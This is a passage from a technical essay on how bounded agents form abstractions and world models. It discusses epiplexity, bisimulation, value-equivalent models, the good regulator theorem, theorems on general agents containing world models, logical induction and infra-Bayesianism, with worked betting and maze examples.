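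Suppose only two programs are available for the golden mean string, one for a fair coin and another, 30 bits longer, for the true rule. As with Solomonoff induction, the longer program gives the shorter total length after about 90 symbols. The epiplexity then rises by 30 bits, and the apparent randomness falls from 1 bit per symbol to two thirds of a bit. Epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data in this way.

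The result for the pseudorandom generator is very different from the one causal states gave. If a generator stretches a 128-bit random seed into a million bits, the ordinary entropy of its output is 128 bits. For an observer with a realistic time limit, the time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is close to that of a coin-tossing program. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for secure generators. They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the data's length, which is far less structure than natural data seem to contain, and it doesn't identify a specific example.

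| Measure | Cost it counts | Limit on computing time? | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal states | Memory of the past | No | Exact probabilities |
| Information bottleneck | Memory of the past | No | Exact probabilities, what matters, the price β |
| Model restricted by behaviour | Number of states | No | Exact probabilities, the agent's behaviour |
| Epiplexity | Length of the program | Yes | The machine or model family, the time limit |

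A program's length differs from the amount of the past it must store while running. A program for the golden mean rule might take dozens of bits but needs to store only the last symbol. The definition of epiplexity doesn't limit working memory separately, though Finzi and colleagues note that such a limit could be added.

The definition also ignores the time it takes to find the best program. As with limited Solomonoff induction, ciphers illustrate the problem, because the secret key to a set of encrypted messages counts as learnable structure even if no learner could ever discover it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" that ignores how learning is carried out.

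In practice, Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only neural networks and counting the computation used to train them. A network with 100 million weights that trains on a billion tokens and then encodes another billion uses about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area under the training curve above its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a billion bits. A more rigorous method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. The simpler estimates are typically several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method provides a low-compute signal that a network could use to improve its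 own representations during training.

### Three paradoxes and the experiments behind them

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to resolve three conflicts between information theory and the practice of machine learning.

The chess program AlphaZero started from little more than the rules of chess and ended up with megabytes of useful weights, even though, according to classical theory, a fixed calculation can't add information to data. To study this, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, they quickly learned to predict perfectly, so both epiplexity and apparent randomness were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the output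 looked entirely random and epiplexity was again low. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. The programs for the three rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

Classical theory also implies that the order of the data doesn't matter, since learning *A* and then *B* gives the same total information as learning *B* and then *A*. For an observer with limited time, the order can matter a great deal. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of chess games, giving one network the moves followed by the final position and another the final position followed by the moves. The second task is harder because it requires working out how the game could have reached that position. With enough computation, the second order gave higher loss and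 higher epiplexity.

After some further training, the second network was about as good as the first at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. It had therefore learned more that was useful for other tasks, even though it predicted its original data less well. This is a problem for any theory that judges a model only by how well it predicts the data it was built for, but a comparison of two orderings in one game is limited evidence.

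The last conflict is that a model trained to predict data can learn methods that the process generating the data never used, whereas the common view is that it can at best reproduce that process. A mystery novelist, for example, can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work backwards from the clues. In one experiment, networks saw part of a table of probabilities for eight symbols, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. They learned to look up the probabilities they could see and to estimate the hidden ones by counting, although the program that generated the data never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the networks could see all of it or none of it.

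The experiment most relevant to the choice between the two foundations uses rule 54 again. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out the rows in between. At small budgets the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget the step-by-step network suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that the direct network had been learning more and more about moving patterns and their collisions, while the step-by-step network had found the exact rule and applied it 48 times. They infer this from the loss and the description lengths, not from examining the networks' inner workings.

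If Finzi and colleagues are right, the best model for a small computing budget was longer than the exact truth and made of different concepts. That is hard to reconcile with the view of abstraction as a rough copy of an ideal model, because extra computation first made the model more elaborate and then made most of it unnecessary. The largest budgets did lead to the exact rule, as the shortcut view implies, but Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual. For example, a physicist with unlimited computation might predict the weather from the laws of particles, but no forecaster will ever have a large enough computer.

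They also compared text, chess and images, using networks of up to 160 million weights and about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but had the lowest epiplexity, because over 99% of that information was unpredictable detail in individual pixels. Language again ranked first in an extrapolation to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations. Text's high epiplexity may help explain why training on it transfers so widely to other tasks.

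Another comparison used published results for language models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 125 billion tokens. A method that favoured the kinds of text on which loss was falling fastest gave higher epiplexity and better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling. But faster learning and wider transfer could have a common cause, so this doesn't show that raising epiplexity improves transfer.

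### Dependence on the budget and the model family

Epiplexity depends on the observer, and Finzi and colleagues don't intend otherwise. In the rule 54 experiment, the amount of structure in the same data starts low, rises, and then falls again as the observer's compute budget grows. This dependence is an advantage for a theory of bounded agents, because the budget is a real property of the agent.

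Dependence on the choice of machine is harder to defend. The shortest total description is as stable as in limited Solomonoff induction, but the split between structure and randomness can change much more. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and leaves a log loss of 9,000, while another has 5,000 bits and leaves 5,001. The first gives a total one bit shorter, so the epiplexity is 1,000. On a machine where the first program takes two more bits to write, the second gives the shorter total and the epiplexity rises to 5,000, although the best total has changed by only one bit.

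The experimental estimates also depend on the family of networks and on how the data are encoded. If Finzi and colleagues had tested only networks that predict the final row directly, they wouldn't have seen the sudden drop for rule 54 at that budget. Converting images from pixels into a vocabulary of learned patches considerably raised the images' estimated epiplexity.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that someone who sees only a simulator's output can learn a great deal from it, but that the output's epiplexity can fall sharply for someone who also has the simulator's code. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) addresses such problems by distinguishing measured epiplexity from an ideal target, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden facts about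 its environment. It recommends reporting measured epiplexity together with the modelling choices and resources used to obtain it. This makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't determine which family of models suits a given agent.

Epiplexity also measures how much structure a learner can extract, whether or not the learner needs it. Finzi and colleagues warn that a network can learn a great deal from data with high epiplexity and still learn nothing relevant to a particular task. The golden mean string has the same epiplexity for someone betting on the next symbol as for someone counting 1s over a year, if both use the same program and time limit.

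## Abstractions judged by the decisions they support

Suppose a gambler guesses each symbol of the golden mean process before it appears and wins 1 point for every correct guess. Remembering the last symbol does not improve the gambler's average score. After a 1, the next symbol is certain to be 0, and after a 0, either guess is right half the time. A gambler who remembers the last symbol wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of a point per step on average. A gambler with no memory who always guesses 0 also averages 2/3.

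In a second game, a correct guess of 1 earns 2 points and a correct guess of 0 still earns 1. The gambler with no memory still averages 2/3 of a point per step, whichever symbol they always guess. The gambler who remembers the last symbol can guess 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, averaging 1 point per step. Knowing the last symbol reduces log loss by 0.252 bits per symbol in both games, but it doesn't raise the average score in the first game and raises it by a third of a point per step in the second.

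How well a summary predicts is a poor guide to how much it helps someone decide. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, usually judge a summary by how much reward an agent can earn with it.

### Which states an agent can merge

One of the strictest standards is bisimulation. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, define two states *s* and *s*′ as bisimilar if, for every action *a* and every group *C* of bisimilar states,

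$$R(s,a)=R(s',a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a)$$

Here *R* is the immediate reward and *P* is the probability of moving into the group. An agent can treat each group as a single state without losing any reward. Bisimulation resembles the grouping of pasts into causal states, but it ignores anything that never affects a reward. For example, causal states for a street would have to track an advertisement that flashed in a pattern, while an agent using bisimulation could ignore it.

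In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared bisimulation with several looser standards. One merges two states if each action has the same long-run value in both, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A looser one merges states that share a best action. In the first betting game, the gambler must remember the last symbol under the two stricter standards, because a guess of 0 always wins after a 1 but wins only half the time after a 0. Under the loosest, the gambler can forget it, since 0 is a best guess either way. When a correct 1 pays double, the best guess depends on the last symbol, so the gambler must remember it under all three standards.

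Merging states by their best action can go wrong when actions affect what happens later. Imagine two rooms, each with a lever that pays 10 points in the left room and 2 in the right. The best action in both rooms is to pull the lever, so this standard merges them, and an agent in the corridor can't tell which room to enter. (The gambler avoids this problem because guesses don't affect the string.)

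States are rarely exactly equivalent, so it matters how much an agent loses by merging states that are only similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman proved a bound on this loss in 2016. Suppose an agent merges states only if the long-run value of each action differs by at most ε between them, and a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value. Then the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

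With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, and an ε of 0.01 can reduce the agent's total by at most 2. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, but the bound on the loss is 200, so it guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller, but it suggests that far-sighted agents need finer distinctions.

These standards are somewhat circular for a learner. An agent needs to know the values of states to find out which states have the same values, but the abstraction is partly meant to make those values easier to work out.

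### False models that give the right values

An agent can simplify its predictions as well as its list of states. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed the value equivalence principle in 2020. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a model only has to produce the same value updates as the real environment, and only for a chosen set of policies and value functions. For each policy, the model must correctly predict the sum of the immediate reward and the average value of the next state.

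A model can meet this standard even if it always predicts the wrong outcome. Suppose an action takes the agent to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10, with equal probability, and a third room is worth 5. A model in which the action always leads to the third room gives the correct average value of 5. Its log loss is infinite because it assigns probability zero to both possible outcomes, but an agent using it would still correctly choose this action over one worth 4. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a model of roughly this kind.

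The false model fails when the agent's goals change. If the third room becomes worth 10 and the others nothing, the model predicts a value of 10 for an action that is worth 0. Each new way of valuing the rooms adds an equation the model must satisfy. The three rooms' probabilities must add up to 1, so only two of them are free, and two sufficiently different valuations rule out every model but the true one. With a million possible next states, it would take 999,999 valuations. An agent can therefore use a wildly inaccurate model if it has few goals, but needs an exact one if it has to serve every goal.

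### How much detail to buy

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits a description needs to stay within a given average error. The information bottleneck is a version that measures the error in bits of surprise. For an agent that acts, the error can be measured as lost reward instead.

In the second betting game, a gambler who saves memory by following the bottleneck's rule and recording only half of the 1s gets half of the possible gain. But a rule designed for the bet gets the same gain with less memory.

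| Share of the possible gain | Memory with the rule for prediction (bits) | Memory with the best rule for this bet (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.143 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.317 | 0.168 |
| 75% | 0.541 | 0.408 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.918 |

To get half of the gain, the best rule is to guess 1 after 73% of the 0s and after 23% of the 1s. This rule makes mistakes in both directions, whereas the bottleneck's rule never records a false 1. False 1s are tolerable here because a gambler who mistakes a 0 for a 1 loses only half a point on average. When memory is short, an agent's purpose therefore affects both how much it should remember and which mistakes it should make.

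In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy apply the same trade-off to learning. An agent that is uncertain about its environment learns a simpler model instead of the exact one. Among the models that lose no more than a tolerated amount of reward, it chooses the one that requires the least information about the environment. Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on the reward lost during learning that depends on the information in the chosen model, rather than on all the information about the environment.

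For example, suppose there are 1,000 slot machines, each with a fixed payout that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Finding the best machine takes about 10 bits of information and 1,000 tries. Finding the first machine that pays at least 0.9 takes about 4.7 bits and ten tries on average. Stopping at the first machine that pays enough is Simon's rule for selling a house, but with a reason for choosing the threshold.

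A learner also has to decide when to make its abstraction finer. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, limits the error in an agent's estimates of the best obtainable reward by splitting it into two parts:

$$\text{value error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}$$

The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the real one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.05. If practice reduces the learning error from 0.05 to 0.005, the bound falls from 1.0 to 0.55, but further practice cannot bring it below 0.5. Rosas therefore proposes that an agent start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

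Rosas tested the rule on three small standard problems. In Four Rooms the agent finds its way through a building, in Taxi it collects and delivers a passenger, and in DoorKey it fetches a key to open a door. Under the rule, the agent achieved the best possible performance with an effective 32%, 16% and 13% of the original state-action combinations, respectively. Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of them. Most of the reduction in Four Rooms came from merging states, while in Taxi it came from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations.

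In a fourth problem, the agent looks after a ring of computers that are more likely to fail when their neighbours are down, and it can restart one at a time. As Rosas added computers, the agent could discard a growing share of the information and still get 99% of the reward available with full detail. It kept mostly information about local patterns of failure, such as how many neighbouring machines were down.

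These results show that a lot of detail can be useless for a task even when no two states are exactly equivalent. But the problems were small, and the method uses their known rules to measure how different two situations are. An agent still learning the rules would have to estimate those differences from experience. Rosas leaves this for future work, so the circularity remains in practice.

### Longer skills and simpler states

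What an agent needs to track also depends on how often it makes decisions. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone driving to a grocery store. A driver who plans each turn has to know which lane the car is in. If "drive to the store" is a single skill, the planner only needs to know roughly where in the city the car is, because the skill includes choosing lanes.

They prove a general version of this. If a way of grouping states is good enough for planning with a set of skills, it is also good enough for planning with longer skills made by joining those skills end to end. The planner only has to predict where each longer skill ends and how much reward it collects along the way, so it may be able to merge states that it previously had to keep apart.

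The golden mean process has a similar property. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 differs by 50 percentage points depending on whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1. For a symbol ten steps ahead, the difference is only about 0.1 points, so someone who bets that far ahead can forget the last symbol and do almost as well.

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained planners to move a simulated four-legged robot through a maze using 29 measurements of its body and position. The planners used skills lasting 5, 10, 16 or 20 steps, and the researchers limited the number of bits in each planner's summary of the situation. With plenty of bits, all the planners did about equally well. As the limit tightened, those with the shortest skills failed first. In one comparison, summaries for 20-step skills contained about 56 bits, compared with about 121 for 5-step skills, yet the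 robot's position could be read more accurately from the smaller summaries. The planners with longer skills had dropped much of the information about joint angles and speeds.

However, the skills still used all 29 measurements at every step, so the method removed the details from the planner but not from the agent as a whole. Across six harder tasks, the method succeeded 60% of the time on average, while the best rival, which learned no explicit model of the environment, succeeded 71% of the time.

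### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim about what an agent has to keep is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator controls a system's outcomes, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible.

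The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A model also only has to be a simplified image of the system. Suppose a tank stays at the right level as long as a valve is open, whatever the inflow. The simplest good regulator always leaves the valve open, and this constant response counts as a model of the tank. The definition of "good" is also odd, because a broken heater that always keeps a house at exactly 5°C counts as good for making the outcome perfectly predictable.

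Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that applies to more kinds of agent. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the agent senses more. But the belief may be as uninformative as "the temperature is somewhere in the acceptable range", and another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. They use this result to explain simple robots that seem to do their jobs without any model.

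Bradly Alicea and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the original theorem can still guide research on world models. They view a regulator as a compressed representation that keeps enough variety to match all of a system's possible outcomes, according to JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), an announcement from their institute. This is a reasonable aim for a designer, but the theorem doesn't show that every successful agent has such a representation.

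### What success at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reject the good regulator theorem as evidence that agents have models, because a policy that always takes the same action can satisfy that theorem. Their own theorem is more informative because it requires agents to be competent at a wide range of goals in the same environment.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

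Let *p* be the probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate *p̂* that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses a series of either-or goals. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot meets the goal if it raises its left arm and the door then opens at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or if it raises its right arm and the door then opens more than *k* times. The best robot raises its right arm when *k* is below 30 and switches to its left arm at *k* = 30, because 30 is the median number of openings. An observer who knows nothing about the door can therefore estimate the 30% from the value of *k* at which the robot switches arms.

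A hundred pushes correspond to a goal with 201 subgoals. For a perfect robot, the bound on the error is then 4.6 percentage points. For a robot that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one, the bound is 14.5 points with 100 pushes and 1.4 points with 10,000. So even a modest rate of success at very long goals requires accurate information about the door. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound for a perfect robot with 100 pushes would be about 0.3 points, three times the probability of the door opening, and so would allow the robot to estimate that probability as zero.

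The theorem does not apply to agents that only care about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action gives it the best chance of reaching its target, but not how good that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

Looking further ahead matters because it gives the agent more things to compare. The gambler looks only one step ahead. When a correct 1 pays double, guessing 1 after a 0 shows only that the gambler thinks the probability of a 1 is at least 1/3. But if the gambler bets well at every possible payoff, the payoff at which they switch from guessing 0 to guessing 1 reveals the exact probability.

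Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. Because these agents planned with explicit models they had learned, the test shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without a model will develop one.

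The theorem has a similar limit. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They conclude that no method of training a general agent can avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. This seems right for the class of goals they consider, however the agent stores what it has learned.

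### What the goals refer to

The theorem also takes the list of states as given, which leaves out much of what a theory of abstraction has to explain. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the true state. The agent must now succeed more than half as often as the best agent, because one that chose between the two options by coin toss would reveal nothing.

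Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. Suppose the robot can aim either for the door to open on one push or for it to stay shut on *s* pushes in a row. If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, the best robot aims for it to stay shut when *s* is 3 (a 34% chance) and to open when *s* is 4 (when the chance of staying shut falls to 24%). These two choices alone place the probability of opening between about 27.6% and 31.8%.

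Cifuentes points out that, strangely, the extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent could then achieve a goal without knowing it had done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent no longer needs to know the underlying world. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study agents that can't see the full state but can restart repeatedly, and they recover a model that predicts observations. The kind of model that competence requires therefore depends on whether the goals refer to hidden states or to observations.

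How much an agent must know also depends on what may change. Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment. If a lamp and a buzzer always come on together, an agent can plan well without knowing which triggers the other, until someone disconnects one of them.

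### Good models of a few places

An agent that had to do as well as possible on every bet about the future could merge only pasts in the same causal state, so the best summary for prediction would also be its best summary for decisions. Similarly, the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that as an agent's goals become longer and more varied, its information about the environment has to approach the exact truth, as we would expect if abstraction is a shortcut.

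Real agents don't get close to this limit. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent of a simple kind is less than optimal, no bound on its failure rate short of total failure holds for goals of every length. Small weaknesses compound over long goals. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best agent to succeed at one step, it is only 37% as likely to succeed at a goal that repeats the step 100 times, and less than 1% as likely at 500 repetitions.

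Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, its choices must reflect an accurate probability for that transition, even if the agent is badly wrong about others. Deciding which transitions pass requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them. Someone who already knows the environment can therefore use the procedure to audit an agent, but the agent couldn't use it to discover where its own model was good.

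They illustrate the result with a maze of 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent took nearly the best route to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. The experiment shows that good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another, even in the same maze. It doesn't show how often real tasks involve transitions that fail the test, because they chose the locations to produce this contrast.

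The main objection to judging abstractions by the decisions they support is that a summary that is perfect for one task may have lost information the next task needs. For example, a gambler who plays for equal payoffs has no reason to remember the last symbol. If a correct 1 starts to pay double, that gambler earns a third of a point less per step than one who remembered it, until they notice that the last symbol now matters.

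The objection still allows an agent to discard some information, but a bounded agent has to guess what it will want in the future before it can decide what to forget. If the gambler thinks there is a 10% chance that the payoffs will change, remembering the last symbol adds an average of a thirtieth of a point per step. Whether that justifies using 0.918 bits of memory depends on what else the memory could hold.

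## Learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Most useful knowledge covers only part of the world. The agent in the maze, for example, found good routes to some places and got lost on the way to others. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, but nobody can use it to work out the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A Bayesian hypothesis, however, has to give a probability to every possible observation, because Bayes' rule uses those probabilities to update belief in the hypothesis. Someone who knows only a partial law therefore has to make up probabilities for whatever the law doesn't cover.

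A wrong guess in the made-up part can lead Bayesian updating to reject a true law. "A 1 is never followed by a 1" is true of the golden mean process, but it doesn't determine how often a 1 follows a 0. Suppose an observer guesses 50%, but the machine is a variant that prints a 1 after only a tenth of its 0s, so that one symbol in eleven is a 1. The completed hypothesis loses 1 bit after every 0 and nothing after a 1, an average of 0.91 bits per symbol. A coin that prints a 1 with probability 1/11 loses only 0.44. After 100 symbols, the odds have typically shifted towards the coin by a factor of about 2⁴⁷, and the observer is almost certain that the coin hypothesis is right, even though it allows two 1s in a row.

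A more careful observer could treat the unknown percentage as a latent variable and learn it from the data. That works here, but it adds to the law again by assuming that the symbols after a 0 come from a coin with a fixed bias. They might instead follow a pattern that is too hard to compute, or an opponent might choose them.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction can use a partial law without completing it, but it was first developed to handle a different problem, uncertainty about mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. An ideal Bayesian must therefore know every digit of π without calculating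 any of them, whereas a person who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly put the chance of a 7 at 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues represent such a person's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the person's probability for the statement. Each day, a slow theorem prover outputs a few more results. The traders are computer programs that take all prices up to and including the current day's as input, then buy or sell shares. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

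A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To test this, we value its holdings every day in each way consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader can profit without making predictions about everything. Suppose a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and they will be worth at least $10. The trader doesn't need to work out which statement is true or what either is about.

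Prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices, so the market might have no stable prices at all. Take the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". A trader could buy it whenever its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at any other price, so no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm adds one more program from a list of all efficient traders, combines the programs' trades, and searches for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing.

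They point out that the same method could predict a stream of observations, such as the bits of a webcam image. On the golden mean string, one trader could sell a share in "the next symbol is 1" after every 1 and do nothing after a 0. If the price after a 1 stayed at 14.7 cents, this trader would gain 14.7 cents every time and never have more than 85.3 cents at stake. A market that meets the criterion must therefore bring this price down towards zero. The trader's strategy doesn't depend on how often a 1 follows a 0, and it loses nothing if that frequency changes.

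### What the market learns, and how slowly

Garrabrant and colleagues prove, among other results, that the prices in every market meeting the criterion settle down and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. Such a market also learns patterns long before the prover confirms them. Suppose an efficient program generates one true statement a day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that the hundredth would take centuries. From some day on, the market gives each new statement a probability close to 1 on the day it appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

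The market also learns to price statements it can't predict. If no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs come to total about $1, even before anyone has had time to run the program.

None of this requires a grain of truth. The observer of a fair coin described earlier swings forever between near-certainty of one false hypothesis and near-certainty of another. The essay *Radical Probabilism* counts this as irrational, because a bettor could repeatedly buy shares in one hypothesis at 10 cents and sell them at 90. A Bayesian can fix the problem by considering every possible bias of the coin. But if the coin then lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, the estimated chance of heads swings between about 1/6 and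 5/6. The Bayesian can add this pattern too, but a critic can then look for another. The essay leaves open whether any prior could survive every such example, but suggests that such a prior would probably be useless or uncomputable.

The weakness of logical induction is that its guarantees hold only in the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the market would still meet the criterion, which allows any finite number of bad days. It is also impossible to calculate how long to wait. Suppose we could compute deadlines by which the price of any provable statement must pass 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. The price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. We could then determine whether any given statement is provable, which no general procedure can do.

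Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of their logical induction algorithm "abysmal", and the algorithm can't focus its computation on a question that matters. This is a serious gap for a theory of bounded agents, who constantly have to choose what to think about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, offers logical induction only as a partial solution.

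### Guarding against everything a law allows

Infra-Bayesianism keeps hypotheses but allows them to be incomplete. Vanessa Kosoy and a colleague who writes as Diffractor presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that it is meant to model agents that don't or can't consider their true environment possible when they start learning.

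In this theory, a hypothesis *M* assigns to each action *a* a set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over what might happen next. The law "a 1 is never followed by a 1" allows only one distribution after a 1, which puts all the probability on 0. After a 0, it allows every distribution over 0 and 1. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the more practical example of a household robot. It can predict how objects move with ordinary probabilities, but it can only narrow down people's behaviour to a set of distributions.

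The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in its set. The most it can guarantee itself is therefore

$$G(M)=\max_{a}\;\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward}]$$

The gambler earns 2 points for correctly guessing 1 and 1 point for correctly guessing 0, but now knows only the incomplete law. After a 1, guessing 0 earns 1 point for certain. After a 0, the gambler can randomize, choosing the probability of guessing 1.

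| Share of guesses that are "1" | Average points if a 0 comes | Average points if a 1 comes | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Half | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Guessing 1 a third of the time guarantees an average of 2/3 of a point, provided that whatever chooses the symbols can't see the guess first. A Bayesian who started by treating all frequencies as equally likely would guess 1 the first time, expecting an average of 1 point but with no guarantee. If the first two 0s were each followed by another 0, the Bayesian would lower the probability of a 1 to 1/4 and switch to guessing 0.

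On the golden mean process itself, the cautious gambler averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 7/9 of a point per step. A gambler who knew the whole rule would average 1 point, and one who knew only the overall frequency of 1s would average 2/3. The incomplete law therefore adds 1/9 of a point, which is a third of what the last symbol adds for someone who knows everything about the process. This result is useful for a theory of abstraction because it shows how to put a value on a partial truth without first completing it.

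### What an agent can learn from incomplete hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent can start with many incomplete hypotheses and learn which to rely on. If it knew a true hypothesis *M* from the start, it could guarantee an average reward of *G*(*M*) per round. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret over *T* rounds as *T* × *G*(*M*) minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that *M* allows. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the agent's average reward approaches at least *G*(*M*).

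The theory still requires a grain of truth, but a much smaller one. At least one hypothesis must be true, but a hypothesis such as "a 1 is never followed by a 1" can be true even in a world far too complicated for any agent to describe. The environment may change over time and react to the agent's past actions, as long as the hypothesis remains true.

The current bounds cover two main kinds of problem. In the first, the agent repeatedly chooses between actions, and linear equations determine which distributions are possible. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved a bound that grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy proved a bound that grows only linearly with the dimension, which makes it about twenty times smaller for a class with twenty dimensions, other things being equal.

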